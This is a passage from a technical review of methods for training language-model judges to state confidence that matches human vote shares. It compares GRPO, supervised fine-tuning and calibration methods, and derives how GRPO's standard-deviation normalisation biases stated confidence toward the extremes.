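The comparison also leaves out the untrained Gemma and Qwen, so we can't tell from it how much GRPO helped. Supervised fine-tuning with reasoning reached 72.5% on Gemma and 71.9% on Qwen, too close to GRPO's results to tell apart on 1,000 items. The supervised models had higher F1 scores than the Brier-trained ones, 0.627 to 0.622 on Gemma and 0.642 to 0.556 on Qwen. The Brier-trained Qwen also scored below GPT-4, which had an F1 of 0.618.

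One smaller test did use the probabilities. On 900 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two chatbots' answers, Gemma 1.0 won 43% of human votes against its successor. Six predictions of this win rate ranged from 31% to 74%, and the closest two missed by about 7 percentage points. The researchers report that the fine-tuned models came closer to the human figure. But a win rate is an average over all prompts, so a model that gave a probability of 0.43 for every prompt would have matched it exactly.

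The last test, JudgeBench, has pairs with an objectively right answer in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Training a model to predict popular opinion might make it worse at recognising correct answers. The Brier-trained Gemma scored 46.6% and Qwen 44.9%, close to the 44.6% of the much larger Gemini-1.5-pro. Li and colleagues conclude that the training did no harm here, but they again give no scores for the untrained models, so the training may have raised or lowered the small models' accuracy.

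### More prompts or a better method?

Li and colleagues also conclude that, for a fixed number of votes, GRPO on many single labels works better than supervised fine-tuning on fewer averaged labels. But the GRPO training also used ten times as many questions, so the better result might be due to either the method or the extra questions.

An appendix partly separates the effect of the training method from that of the data. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen on the 5,000 prompts with ten votes each. This improved agreement and ECE over the untrained model but did worse than GRPO on 50,000 single votes, which suggests that the variety of prompts matters a lot. They didn't test a supervised method on the 50,000 single votes.

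The supervised method was also at a disadvantage because it trained the model to write a particular string of digits, with a loss that ignores how far apart the numbers are. If the target is 0.7, the loss penalizes putting probability on 0.6 as much as putting the same probability on 0.1. The Brier reward takes the distance into account.

The more usual approach skips the written number and trains the probabilities that the model assigns to the verdicts. With $q$ as the probability of B, the loss on an item is

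$$-\hat p\ln q-(1-\hat p)\ln(1-q),$$

which is lowest at $q=\hat p$. It is the log reward with its sign reversed, averaged over the votes. Because $q$ is a smooth function of the model's weights, ordinary gradient descent can move it straight towards 0.7 without sampling any responses.

This loss also works with single votes, so learning from one vote at a time is not an advantage unique to reinforcement learning. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) compared training on averaged labels with training on single labels drawn from the same annotators. With the full set of annotations, the two methods did not differ significantly. Both had a calibration error of 0.019, compared with 0.082 for training on majority labels. When each item had only a few annotators, single labels did better than averaged labels in all 12 comparisons.

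GRPO also used far more computing than supervised fine-tuning. It involved generating 32 responses to each of 50,000 prompts, or 1.6 million in all, while supervised fine-tuning involved three passes over 5,000 examples. The swapped copies double both figures. A developer for whom votes are expensive and computing is cheap might accept the extra computing. But the study doesn't show that GRPO would beat a well-designed supervised method given the same votes.

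### Training on human vote shares directly

There is much better evidence from human data for supervised training on averaged labels, often called soft labels. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) compared soft-label training with training on majority labels, using small classifiers on top of frozen language or image models. The three datasets had about 7 to 100 human labels per item.

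| Dataset | Divergence from human shares: majority labels | Soft labels | Accuracy: majority labels | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI (sentence pairs) | 0.367 | 0.319 | 51.8% | 55.3% |
| Politeness of text | 0.430 | 0.361 | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| Ambiguous photographs | 0.596 | 0.406 | 78.5% | 78.1% |

The divergence fell on all three datasets, without a significant loss of accuracy on any. The abstract gives the average reduction as 32%, but that matches only the reduction on the photograph dataset. The table's figures imply reductions of 13% for ChaosNLI and 16% for politeness, and an average of about 20% across the three.

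The soft-label models still predicted poorly which items people disagree on. On ChaosNLI, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and the annotators' rose from 0.13 to 0.28, a big relative improvement but still low for a dataset with 100 votes per item. These classifiers are also much simpler than a language model that reasons before it answers.

A more relevant comparison comes from Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026), in *Human-Residual Steering*, who tested methods on language model judges, including Gemma-2-9B and a version of Qwen2.5-7B. They used 14 benchmarks with several human ratings per item, covering summaries, conversations, moral dilemmas and other material. Their measure is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when the model's probabilities equal the human shares and about 0.83 when the two don't overlap at all. For Qwen, the averages were:

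| Method | Distance from human ratings |
|---|---|
| Untrained token probabilities | 0.565 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.476 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 0.377 |
| Hidden-state steering | 0.352 |
| Fine-tuning on human rating shares | 0.338 |

Like temperature scaling, Dirichlet calibration adjusts the output probabilities, but it can also raise or lower the probability of particular options, such as a rating the judge almost never gives. Steering adds a small learned correction to the model's activations at one layer without changing its weights. Lyu and colleagues trained the correction with proper scoring rules on human ratings, so their method has the same goal as GRPO with a Brier reward but uses exact gradients. The correction has about 115,000 trainable parameters, compared with 10 million for the fine-tuning.

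This makes GRPO's narrow win over temperature scaling on Gemma less impressive, because temperature scaling was the weakest of the corrections. But Dirichlet calibration's advantage would probably be smaller in a choice between two answers. It was very large on some five-point rating scales but slight on ChaosNLI, where the distance was 0.214, compared with 0.220 for temperature scaling. Nobody has run GRPO on these benchmarks.

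All the methods in this comparison had trouble with preferences between two pieces of code, the task most like the basil item. Steering reduced the distance on that task only from 0.641 to 0.546, though some of the remaining distance is sampling error in the human ratings. The correction also transferred poorly between benchmarks in early experiments, so a developer would need human ratings for each new kind of judgement.

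### Confidence that only ranks, and rewards with a spread

A developer who only wants to know which verdicts to trust may not need agreement rates at all. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* trains a small network to give higher confidence to verdicts that people agree with. Training takes pairs of items, one on which the judge agreed with the human label ($i$) and one on which it didn't ($j$), and counts an error when

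$$C_i<C_j+\gamma.$$

With a margin $\gamma$ of 0.2, confidences of 0.8 and 0.7 count as an error because the gap is only 0.1. The method adjusts $\gamma$ during training. A wide margin separates good verdicts from bad ones more clearly, but may be impossible to achieve if the labels are noisy.

Subtracting 0.1 from every confidence leaves this loss unchanged, so a confidence of 0.8 doesn't mean that 80% of people agree. To choose a cut-off, the developer needs a separate set of human labels, 500 in this study. The researchers aimed for 85% agreement with people and wanted to reach it in at least 90% of random splits of the data. Using a chain of three judges, from Llama3-8B up to GPT-OSS-120B, they got these results:

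| Dataset | Splits that reached 85% agreement | Items the judges kept |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 94.8% | 38.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | 92.7% | 56.4% |
| TL;DR (summaries) | 79.2% | 47.6% |
| HH-RLHF (helpfulness and safety) | 51.6% | 36.9% |

The method beat the other methods on all four datasets but met the 90% goal on only two. A chain that started with a weaker judge missed the goal on all four. The statistical guarantee assumes that people disagree less often as confidence rises, which isn't always true.

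Another approach changes the reward model. An ordinary reward model gives each response a single score, which hides disagreement about how good the response is. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) built one that gives a range of scores. A frozen language model turns the prompt and response into a vector, and a small network starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a score that fits the vector. Repeating this with fresh noise produces many scores for the same response, which can form two clusters if some people would love the response and others would hate it.

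Wang and colleagues report that the scores form more separate clusters on responses that people disagree about, and that using the model as the reward in RLHF improved the resulting chatbots. The spread of scores doesn't directly give an agreement rate, but a developer could estimate one by repeatedly drawing scores for A and B and counting how often B's is higher, then check that share against human votes. The training pairs do little to make this estimate accurate, because the method sets the same gap between the preferred and rejected answers whether the preference was narrow or overwhelming.

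### GRPO with real human answers

Two newer studies have used GRPO with human labels, but neither trains stated confidence. *DramaChain Bench* (2026) trained judges of AI-generated short dramas to match average human scores. It gave less weight to items on which raters disagreed strongly, or left them out. That makes sense for judging quality, but those items matter most for learning agreement rates.

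Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation*, came closer. They used American survey data with about 1,000 training answers to each of 174 questions. Each prompt described a respondent's age, politics, religion and other traits, and Qwen3-4B had to answer as that person. Rewarding the model only for matching the respondent's actual answer encourages it to always give the most common answer.

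To counter this, they added a second reward, which compares how often people in a demographic group gave an answer with how often the model has recently given it for that group. If 70% of the group said yes but the model has recently said yes 90% of the time, another yes earns −0.2 and a no earns +0.2, so training pushes the model back towards 70%.

They compared this with supervised fine-tuning that fits the answer shares directly. The divergence in the table is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the square of the distance that Lyu and colleagues used.

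| Method | Accuracy | Divergence, familiar questions | Divergence, new questions | Match on group differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 39.9% | 0.169 | 0.120 | 0.22 |
| GRPO, accuracy reward | 51.6% | 0.104 | 0.103 | 0.30 |
| GRPO, with the share reward | 52.4% | 0.068 | 0.088 | 0.33 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on shares | 47.2% | 0.0075 | 0.031 | 0.08 |

Accuracy and the match on group differences were measured on familiar questions, with respondents the model had not seen. The share reward brought GRPO closer to the human answers without reducing accuracy on the familiar questions. But the supervised model's divergence from the human answers was about nine times lower than GRPO's on familiar questions and almost three times lower on new ones.

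The last column is the correlation between how each group departs from the overall result in the model's answers and how it departs among real people. The supervised model's correlation was 0.08, which means it had mostly learned each question's overall result and ignored who was answering. Using the same answer shares for every respondent, without a model, produced a divergence of 0.0071 on the familiar questions. On this evidence, the supervised method is the better choice for a developer who needs one agreement rate for one population. GRPO kept more of the differences between groups, which matters if the rate has to change with the population.

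GRPO might do better with stated confidence than it did here. Ma, Liu and colleagues had to keep running totals of the model's answers because a single "yes" can't show whether the model's overall share of "yes" answers is right. When a model states 0.7, that one response contains the whole forecast, so the Brier reward can score it against one person's answer. Jang and colleagues also found that models describe a distribution better than they sample from it, which favours stated numbers.

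## Why can GRPO's normalisation push confidence to the extremes?

Standard GRPO can distort the incentive that a proper reward creates. After subtracting the group's mean reward, GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$. That division can teach a model to state near-certainty even though the reward is highest at the true agreement rate. Bereket and Leskovec demonstrated this problem in August 2025. It arises because the whole group is scored against one randomly drawn label, and the spread of the rewards depends on which label was drawn.

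### Two labels, two standard deviations

Suppose the model has written a group of responses to the basil item. Let $r(c,y)$ be the reward for stating $c$ when the rater's label is $y$. If the rater preferred B, the group's rewards have mean $\mu_1$ and standard deviation $\sigma_1$. If the rater preferred A, they have mean $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$. A share $p$ of raters prefer B, so without the division the expected advantage of response $i$ is

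$$p\,\bigl[r(c_i,1)-\mu_1\bigr]+(1-p)\,\bigl[r(c_i,0)-\mu_0\bigr].$$

This is the response's expected reward minus the group's average expected reward. Subtracting the average shifts every response's expected reward by the same amount, so the response with the highest expected reward still gets the highest advantage.

With the division, the expected advantage becomes

$$\frac{p}{\sigma_1}\,\bigl[r(c_i,1)-\mu_1\bigr]+\frac{1-p}{\sigma_0}\,\bigl[r(c_i,0)-\mu_0\bigr].$$

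The two kinds of label no longer count in the proportions $p$ and $1-p$. Up to a constant factor, these are the advantages the group would get without the division if the agreement rate were a different number, $\tilde p$, where

$$\frac{\tilde p}{1-\tilde p}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma_1}.$$

If the two standard deviations are equal, $\tilde p=p$ and the division does no harm. Otherwise the reward favours the wrong rate.

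These formulas are exact for a given set of responses. Bereket and Leskovec also average over the other responses the model might have sampled. Without the division, this average equals the true advantage multiplied by $(G-1)/G$, which changes the size of the update but not its direction. With the division, they get the weights $1/\sigma_1$ and $1/\sigma_0$ as an approximation for large groups.

Ye and colleagues point out that dividing by the standard deviation removes information about the scale of the rewards. Suppose a developer triples every reward given when the rater prefers A. The best number for the basil item then falls from 0.7 to about 0.44, because mistakes about those raters now count three times as much. But tripling the rewards also triples their standard deviation, so the divided advantages stay the same. Standard GRPO therefore trains the model the same way under both rewards,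 even though they have different best answers.

### Four responses to the basil item

The table uses $p=0.7$, the Brier reward and a group of four responses that state 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The middle columns show each response's reward minus the group mean for each label, and the last two show the expected advantages.

| Stated confidence | Rater prefers B | Rater prefers A | Expected, not divided | Expected, divided |
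|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.085 | +0.215 | +0.005 | −0.66 |
| 0.7 | −0.015 | +0.085 | **+0.015** | −0.03 |
| 0.8 | +0.035 | −0.065 | +0.005 | +0.32 |
| 0.9 | +0.065 | −0.235 | −0.025 | **+0.38** |

Without division by the group's standard deviation, a stated confidence of 0.7 has the highest expected advantage and 0.9 has the lowest. With the division, 0.9 has the highest, and training makes the correct answer slightly less likely.

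The rewards have a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.057 when the rater prefers B and 0.168 when the rater prefers A. All four responses lean towards B, so a label for B gives them similar, high rewards, while a label for A separates the cautious responses from the confident ones. Dividing by $\sigma$ multiplies the differences by about 18 for a B label and by about 6 for an A label. Relative to the seven raters who prefer B, the three who prefer A therefore have a third of the influence they should. GRPO in effect treats the agreement rate as 0.87, and the closest stated confidence in the group is 0.9.

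### Why the number keeps climbing

The model will tend to state higher confidence in its next responses, which makes the distortion worse. The table shows $\tilde p$ for four possible groups, using the basil item and the Brier reward.

| Responses in the group | $\sigma_0/\sigma_1$ | Rate that GRPO trains towards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
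| 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 2.96 | 0.87 |
| 0.8, 0.85, 0.9, 0.95 | 6.89 | 0.94 |

The second group is symmetrical around 0.5, so the division does no harm. As the responses move up, the target also moves up and stays above them. Bereket and Leskovec found the same pattern when they simulated groups of 1,000 responses with $p=0.7$. The divided advantages were close to the true ones when the model chose numbers uniformly at random. They favoured overconfident numbers when the model's choices clustered around the true rate, and favoured them more when most choices were near 1.

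Nothing stops the climb because normalisation removes a balance that the Brier reward otherwise provides. When a group's responses all lie close to some number $c$, raising the stated number slightly changes the Brier reward at a rate of $2(1-c)$ if the rater prefers B and $-2c$ if the rater prefers A. At $c=0.7$, these rates are 0.6 and −1.4. If seven labels in ten favour B, the upward and downward effects are equal, since $0.7\times0.6=0.3\times1.4$. The labels for A are fewer, but each has a larger effect, which keeps the stated number at the true rate.

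Dividing by $\sigma$ makes every label push equally hard. If $\bar c$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the numbers in a tightly bunched group, the expected advantage is approximately

$$(2p-1)\,\frac{c_i-\bar c}{s}.$$

On the basil item, this is higher for higher numbers, wherever the group is. The formula has the same factor, $2p-1$, as the expected reward under absolute error, which is highest at certainty, as an earlier section showed. So when responses are close together, GRPO with a Brier reward trains the model almost as absolute error would. It moves the number towards 1 if most raters prefer B and towards 0 if most prefer A. If raters split evenly, the labels cancel out at every value of $c$, so training doesn't keep the number at 0.5. As with absolute error, rescaling the numbers later can't recover the agreement rates.

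The effect can be calculated exactly for a group of two responses, one stating 0.7 and the other 0.95. After division by the group's standard deviation, the response with the higher reward always gets an advantage of +1 and the other gets −1, however large the difference in reward. The 0.95 response gets the higher reward with seven raters in ten, so its expected advantage is $0.7-0.3=+0.4$. Without the division, it is −0.03.

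The log reward behaves the same way. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions and state their confidence. Their paper, *Beyond Binary Rewards*, uses the classical result that, for smooth proper rewards, the slopes for the two labels always have the form $(1-c)\,w(c)$ and $-c\,w(c)$, where $w$ is never negative. For the Brier reward $w$ is 2, and for the log reward it is $1/[c(1-c)]$. For any tightly bunched group, $w$ cancels in the ratio $\sigma_0/\sigma_1$, leaving approximately $c/(1-c)$. This supports Bereket and Leskovec's conjecture that overconfidence occurs under strictly proper rewards in general.

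### Simulated labels and gene experiments

Bereket and Leskovec tested standard GRPO and three methods that don't divide by $\sigma$: GRPO with that step removed, RLOO and PPO. They used the log reward in both experiments, neither of which involved human judgements.

The first experiment used 10,000 simulated questions in 20 categories, each with its own probability of a "yes", drawn at random between 0 and 1. Every question got one label drawn with its category's probability, as in a dataset with one rater per item. The "language model" was a table of adjustable weights used to choose a number from 0.01 to 0.99 for each category. Because the true rates were known and the model could represent all of them, any remaining error had to come from the training.

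With standard GRPO, the table ended up with the highest available confidence for every category with a true rate above 0.5 and the lowest for every category below 0.5. The other three methods came close to the true rates.

The second experiment trained the language model Qwen3-4B to predict the results of real gene-perturbation experiments. The data came from a screen that reduced the activity of about 2,000 genes, one at a time, in human cells. Each prompt named a gene and described a pattern of gene activity by 15 marker genes. The model had to state the probability, from 1% to 99%, that suppressing the gene would strongly affect the pattern. The effect was strong in half the examples, and the test set used genes whose perturbations were not in the training data.

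| Method | Simulated: ECE | AUROC | Accuracy | Genes: ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 75% | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.040 | 0.72 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.038 | 0.72 | 67% |

Accuracy here means the share of forecasts that fall on the correct side of 0.5. It barely differed between methods, because moving a forecast from 0.7 to 0.99 doesn't change which side of 0.5 it is on. A developer who tracked only accuracy, or agreement with the majority of raters, would have missed the fault.

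AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" item gets a higher number than a randomly chosen "no" item. It fell because standard GRPO gave the same extreme number to items with quite different rates. The simulation's ECE of 0.239 is also about what complete collapse would produce. Categories with rates above 0.5 should average about 0.75, so a model that gives them all 0.99 is off by about 0.24 on average.

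The gene result measures standard GRPO long after its validation reward had started to fall. For the other three methods, the researchers chose the checkpoint with the highest validation reward, which was at step 180 for each, and they used the same step for standard GRPO. Stopping standard GRPO at its peak would have given a better-calibrated model, but a developer would need to monitor a proper score to know when to stop.

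The simulation also ruled out clipping as the cause. Standard GRPO had an ECE of 0.239 whether it made one update per batch or ten, and whether the clipping threshold was a normal 0.2 or a very tight 0.001. The other methods' ECE did not exceed 0.008 in any of these settings.

### Does it happen with the Brier reward?

Bereket and Leskovec calculated advantages for the Brier reward but didn't train a model with it. Ye and colleagues did in October 2026, using a much larger model, the 106-billion-parameter GLM-4.5-Air. They trained it to search news articles and forecast events from Polymarket. They ran GRPO with and without the division, under both the Brier and log rewards, and kept everything else the same. Each group had 16 responses.

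The table shows results on 3,188 forecasts of events the model had not trained on, after 39 training steps. The Brier score here is a sum over all possible outcomes, so it runs from 0 to 2. Lower Brier scores and higher log scores are better.

| | Brier reward, divided | Brier reward, not divided | Log reward, divided | Log reward, not divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.763 | 0.673 | 0.779 | 0.687 |
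| Log score | −2.005 | −1.515 | −2.127 | −1.542 |
| Invalid outputs | 121 | 3 | 10 | 13 |

The division made both scores worse under both rewards. The untrained model had a Brier score of 0.731. Training for 39 steps with the division made its forecasts worse, while the same training without the division improved them. The differences in accuracy were again not statistically significant.

Invalid outputs also explain part of the gap under the Brier reward, because they got the worst possible score and the model trained with the division produced 121 of them. Leaving out each model's invalid outputs reduces the gap from 0.09 to about 0.04. Under the log reward, where invalid outputs were rare in both versions, the gap stays at about 0.09.

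To separate the two effects, the researchers also compared only the forecasts that were valid in both versions. The division still made the scores significantly worse and the forecasts more extreme. Most of the damage was to calibration, not to how well the model distinguished likely events from unlikely ones. This matches the earlier finding on a different task, with a model about 25 times larger. The result still concerns events with one eventual outcome, not the share of people who agree.

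Ye and colleagues also extend the theory to any number of outcomes. If $p_k$ is the true probability of outcome $k$ and $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of the rewards when $k$ happens, then in large groups the division shifts the target to

$$\tilde p_k\propto\frac{p_k}{\sigma_k}.$$

GRPO's normalisation provably makes the forecast more extreme if likelier outcomes have smaller standard deviations, which is usually the case once a model has learned which outcome to favour. Otherwise, it can flatten the forecast or move probability from one option to another. In a three-way choice between A, B and a tie, for example, the model could end up overstating the probability of a tie. The formula describes the push on a model at one moment, and that push changes as the model's answers change.

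### Did the autorater study avoid the problem?

Li and colleagues used GRPO with one Gemini label per prompt, the setting where the division should push confidence to the extremes. But their models' squared error fell, and they did not report this problem.

They may have dropped the division. Their appendix gives the clipped objective, the penalty for drifting from the reference model and the training settings, but no formula for $A_t$, which it calls only "the advantage estimate". They cite *DeepSeekMath*, which includes the division in its standard version of GRPO.

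If the training used this normalisation, its other settings would probably not have prevented overconfidence. Going through the data once limits memorisation, but the bias arises within each group and doesn't depend on seeing a label twice. The drift penalty had a strength of 0.01, while in the four-response example the advantages for stating 0.9 and 0.7 differ by 0.41 after division. By the formula for the ideal policy under such a penalty, a gap that large would outweigh almost any initial preference for 0.7.

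The collapse may also have happened without showing up in the metrics. ECE against majority labels doesn't penalise near-certainty about a divided vote if the verdict matches the majority, and better verdicts alone can lower the squared error.

The published figures suggest that training pushed confidence to the extremes. If a model only writes 0 or 1, its ECE and Brier score both equal its error rate. Qwen trained with the log reward had an ECE of 0.1472 and a Brier score of 0.1474. Gemma trained with the Brier reward had 0.088 and 0.095, compared with 0.083 and 0.122 for temperature scaling. A model that was far too cautious could also have nearly equal scores, but most of the sample outputs were 0.98 or 0.99, which makes that explanation unlikely. The study is therefore only weak evidence that it is safe to keep the division in GRPO's normalisation.

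Damani and colleagues removed the division, following an earlier forecasting paper, and suggested that this might help on examples where the model is badly miscalibrated. They didn't train a version with the division, so their results don't show how much removing it mattered.

Their task also differs in that each response gives its own answer and states a confidence in it, so one response in a group can be right and another wrong. The derivation above assumes that one label applies to every response, so it covers their setting only when all the responses give the same answer and the answer key is uncertain.

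### Removing the division

The remedy is to use $r_i-\mu$ as the advantage, as Dr. GRPO does. Dr. GRPO also changes length averaging, but that change doesn't explain the calibration results, because Bereket and Leskovec left out length averaging in all their runs on the gene data.

Dr. GRPO drops the division by the standard deviation for a different reason, which is that it gives extra influence to very easy and very hard questions. With a fixed answer key, the division multiplies all the advantages for a question by the same factor, so the best answer stays the same. When the labels vary at random, it also changes how much each label counts within a single question, which shifts the best confidence to state.

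Removing the division also makes the advantages much smaller. In the four-response example, they shrink by a factor of 18 when the rater prefers B and by a factor of 6 when the rater prefers A. This may not slow training much, because optimisers such as Adam adapt to the overall size of the gradient. But the drift penalty becomes stronger relative to the reward, so a penalty weight that was harmless before could hold the model near its original answers. Neither Damani and colleagues nor Ye and colleagues used a drift penalty, and Bereket and Leskovec set its weight to 0.001 on the gene data.

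Averaging several raters' labels before computing the reward also reduces the bias, but it requires more labels per item. Dropping the division needs no extra labels, so it works with the single label per item that most datasets contain.

### The case for keeping it

*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* argues that dividing by the reward's standard deviation $\sigma$ adapts the step size to each question. If a question has one right answer and the model finds it with probability $q$, then $\sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$. The paper proves that when $\sigma$ is small, the model's expected reward on the question curves less as the weights change, so a longer step is safe. Dividing by a small $\sigma$ lengthens the step.

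The proof shows faster convergence than plain REINFORCE when the average standard deviation is below 0.4. It assumes a simplified model, exact gradients, one correct answer per question and no interference between the updates for different questions. The researchers measured low interference at the start of training but considerably more by the end.

In their experiments on mathematics, how much the division helped depended on the setting. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the versions with and without the division performed alike for the first 100 iterations. By iteration 300, the version with the division was ahead by about 3 percentage points on easy problems and 7 on hard ones, but the gap then narrowed. With a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve most of its training problems, the two versions finished too close to tell apart over three runs. In a single run on harder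 problems, the version with the division did better.

None of this contradicts the calibration results, because the experiments measured accuracy, not calibration, and the argument relies on a fixed answer key, so that $\sigma$ reflects how often the model is right and not which rater the developer drew. The paper also describes Bereket and Leskovec's remedy as improving calibration but slowing optimisation. Their study reports no such slowdown, and their models without the division were just as accurate and had higher AUROC.

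The evidence therefore favours removing the division when a model is trained on single human labels. A developer who still wants to control the size of the updates could divide by the standard deviation of the rewards across the whole batch. A batch contains hundreds of labels, so no single label changes this standard deviation much, and the labels for A and B would keep nearly their proper weights. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* tested this method, which improved accuracy less than dividing within each group, but didn't measure its effect on stated confidence.

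## Should each reward use one rater or many?

If several people have already rated an item, a developer should combine their votes into one reward. This removes the noise from picking one rater at random and, if the panel is large, most of the bias from dividing by the group's standard deviation. If the developer still has to buy the votes, one vote on each of ten items is usually better for training than ten votes on one item, which would cost the same.

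### Averaging the votes

Suppose an item has $m$ raters with labels $y_1,\dots,y_m$ and averaged label $\hat p$. Each label is 0 or 1, so $y_j^2=y_j$, and the average Brier reward over the raters is

$$-\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}(c-y_j)^2=-c^2+2c\hat p-\hat p=-(c-\hat p)^2-\hat p(1-\hat p).$$

The last term doesn't contain $c$, so it lowers the reward of every response to the item by the same amount (0.21 on the basil item) and cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's mean. Scoring responses against $\hat p$ therefore ranks them exactly as averaging their rewards over all the raters would. Averaging the log reward over the raters also makes $\hat p$ the best confidence to state.

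Averaging over raters removes a lot of noise. For example, the four responses to the basil item stated confidences of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. If GRPO scores them against one randomly drawn rater, without dividing by the group's standard deviation, about 98% of the variance in their advantages comes from which rater it drew and only 2% from differences in expected reward.

The four responses receive rewards of −0.01, 0, −0.01 and −0.04 when scored against $\hat p=0.7$. The mean is −0.015 and the standard deviation is 0.015. The table compares the resulting advantages with those from dividing by the standard deviation separately for each of the ten votes and then averaging.

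| Stated confidence | Average the votes, then divide | Divide for each vote, then average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | +0.33 | −0.66 |
| 0.7 | **+1.00** | −0.03 |
| 0.8 | +0.33 | +0.32 |
| 0.9 | −1.67 | **+0.38** |

Both columns use the same ten people and the same four responses. When the averaging comes first, the truthful response still ranks highest after the division, because GRPO divides all four advantages by the same positive number, which doesn't change their order. When the division comes first, the three raters who prefer A lose most of their influence, for the reason given in the previous section.

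This is why entering ten raters' votes as ten separate training rows doesn't give the same protection. Each row repeats the prompt with one person's vote, and GRPO normalises the rewards within each row before adding up the updates. The ten rows therefore update the model as shown in the right-hand column. They also require ten groups of responses instead of one, and they give items with many votes more weight than items with few.

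All of this is a derivation, not an experimental finding. No published experiment appears to have compared the two orders for stated confidence.

### Evidence from film recommendations

The closest experiment on pooling raters is in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which used Reddit requests for film recommendations. On average, 5.3 people answered each request, and the model answers with a list of 20 films. An existing method, Rank-GRPO, makes each person's reply a separate training example and rewards a film only if that person suggested it.

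People rarely suggest the same films, so a good list scores well or badly depending on whose reply GRPO uses. Before reinforcement learning, the choice of person explained 85% of the variance in the advantages. In 55% of groups, none of the eight lists contained a title the chosen person had named, so the model could learn nothing from those groups. Counting everyone's titles reduced that share to 12%.

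The researchers' method, ReMaRk, rewards a title if anyone who replied suggested it, and samples each request equally often. They tested it on ten combinations of model and dataset, covering films, books and music. ReMaRk reached Rank-GRPO's 2,000-step validation score in 25 to 53% as many steps. After 2,000 steps, its recall, the share of a person's suggestions that appear in the model's list, was 0.8 to 1.6 percentage points higher.

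ReMaRk's advantage was mainly speed. When both methods trained until they stopped improving, ReMaRk did significantly better on the test set in only two of seven comparisons, though it never did significantly worse.

The same pattern appeared on ProtoQA, a set of common-sense questions, each answered by about 100 people. Pooling their answers raised recall by 3.67 points after 250 steps, averaged over three runs. In a single 500-step run, the gain was 0.96 points and no longer statistically significant.

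These tasks are recommendation and question answering, not confidence, and ReMaRk's reward wouldn't work for agreement rates because it counts a film that one person named the same as a film that everyone named. On the basil item, at least one rater chose each answer, so such a reward couldn't distinguish a 7–3 split from a 3–7 split. The researchers' reason for pooling still applies, and they set it out in two propositions.

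### What the two propositions prove

The first proposition compares a reward from one randomly drawn person with a reward averaged over everyone who replied. If the scale of the advantages is fixed, both give the same expected update, and the averaged reward never has the higher variance. The argument needs the reward to be linear in the label. The Brier reward meets this condition, because

$$-(c-y)^2=-c^2+(2c-1)\,y$$

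for labels of 0 and 1. The result therefore extends to stated confidence when GRPO doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation.

The second proposition shows that dividing by the group's standard deviation can greatly magnify small differences between averaged rewards. When every reward is 0 or 1 and a group has eight responses, the standard deviation is between 0.354 and 0.535 unless all the rewards are equal, so dividing by it changes the scale by a factor of at most 1.51 from group to group. Averaged rewards can be much closer together. Suppose one list includes a film that one person in 40 suggested, and the other seven lists have no hits. The rewards are then 1/40 and seven zeros. After the division, the list with the hit has an advantage of 2.47, the same as if all 40 people had suggested the film.

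The researchers compared rewards averaged over different numbers of raters. The table shows validation recall with a fixed scale and with GRPO's usual division.

| People averaged | Fixed scale | Divided by the group's standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.52% | 24.00% |
| 2 | 24.00% | 24.26% |
| 4 | 24.67% | 24.65% |
| All | 24.86% | 23.68% |

Averaging over more people helped throughout with a fixed scale, but with the division, averaging over everyone did worse than using one person. This is a worst case, because these runs sampled requests in proportion to their number of replies, which favours the requests where magnification is greatest. When Li, Jiang and colleagues sampled requests equally, the averaged reward with the division did as well as ReMaRk in three runs. Training with the same combination diverged in an earlier run on a Llama model, which had no controls on list length.

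They also tried averaging Rank-GRPO's advantages after the division, which raised recall by 0.93 points. For stated confidence, that method would reproduce the right-hand column of the basil table, with less noise but the same bias. It is safer for film lists because their rewards of 0 and 1 keep the standard deviations similar, whereas the Brier rewards in the basil group do not.

Magnification can also affect stated confidence. Suppose two responses to the basil item state 0.65 and 0.75. If eight of the ten raters prefer B, the rewards differ by only 0.02, but the division gives 0.75 an advantage of +1 and 0.65 an advantage of −1. If six prefer B, the signs reverse. Without the division, the advantages would be ±0.01 in both cases. When responses are this close, the chance selection of ten raters can determine the direction of a full-sized update.

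### Averaged human labels in GRPO

Contrary to what an earlier section said, there is a study that used GRPO to train stated confidence on items with many human labels. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SHALA-LLM*, trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B to write a probability for each possible label. The reward was 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance between those probabilities and the human vote shares, and they kept GRPO's division. Their results on ChaosNLI, which has 100 raters per item, were:

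| Method | Distance from human votes | Accuracy against majority |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.375 | 60.3% |
| Reward based on majority label | 0.477 | 69.9% |
| Reward based on averaged label | 0.192 | 73.6% |
| Averaged label, weighted by disagreement | 0.181 | 76.8% |

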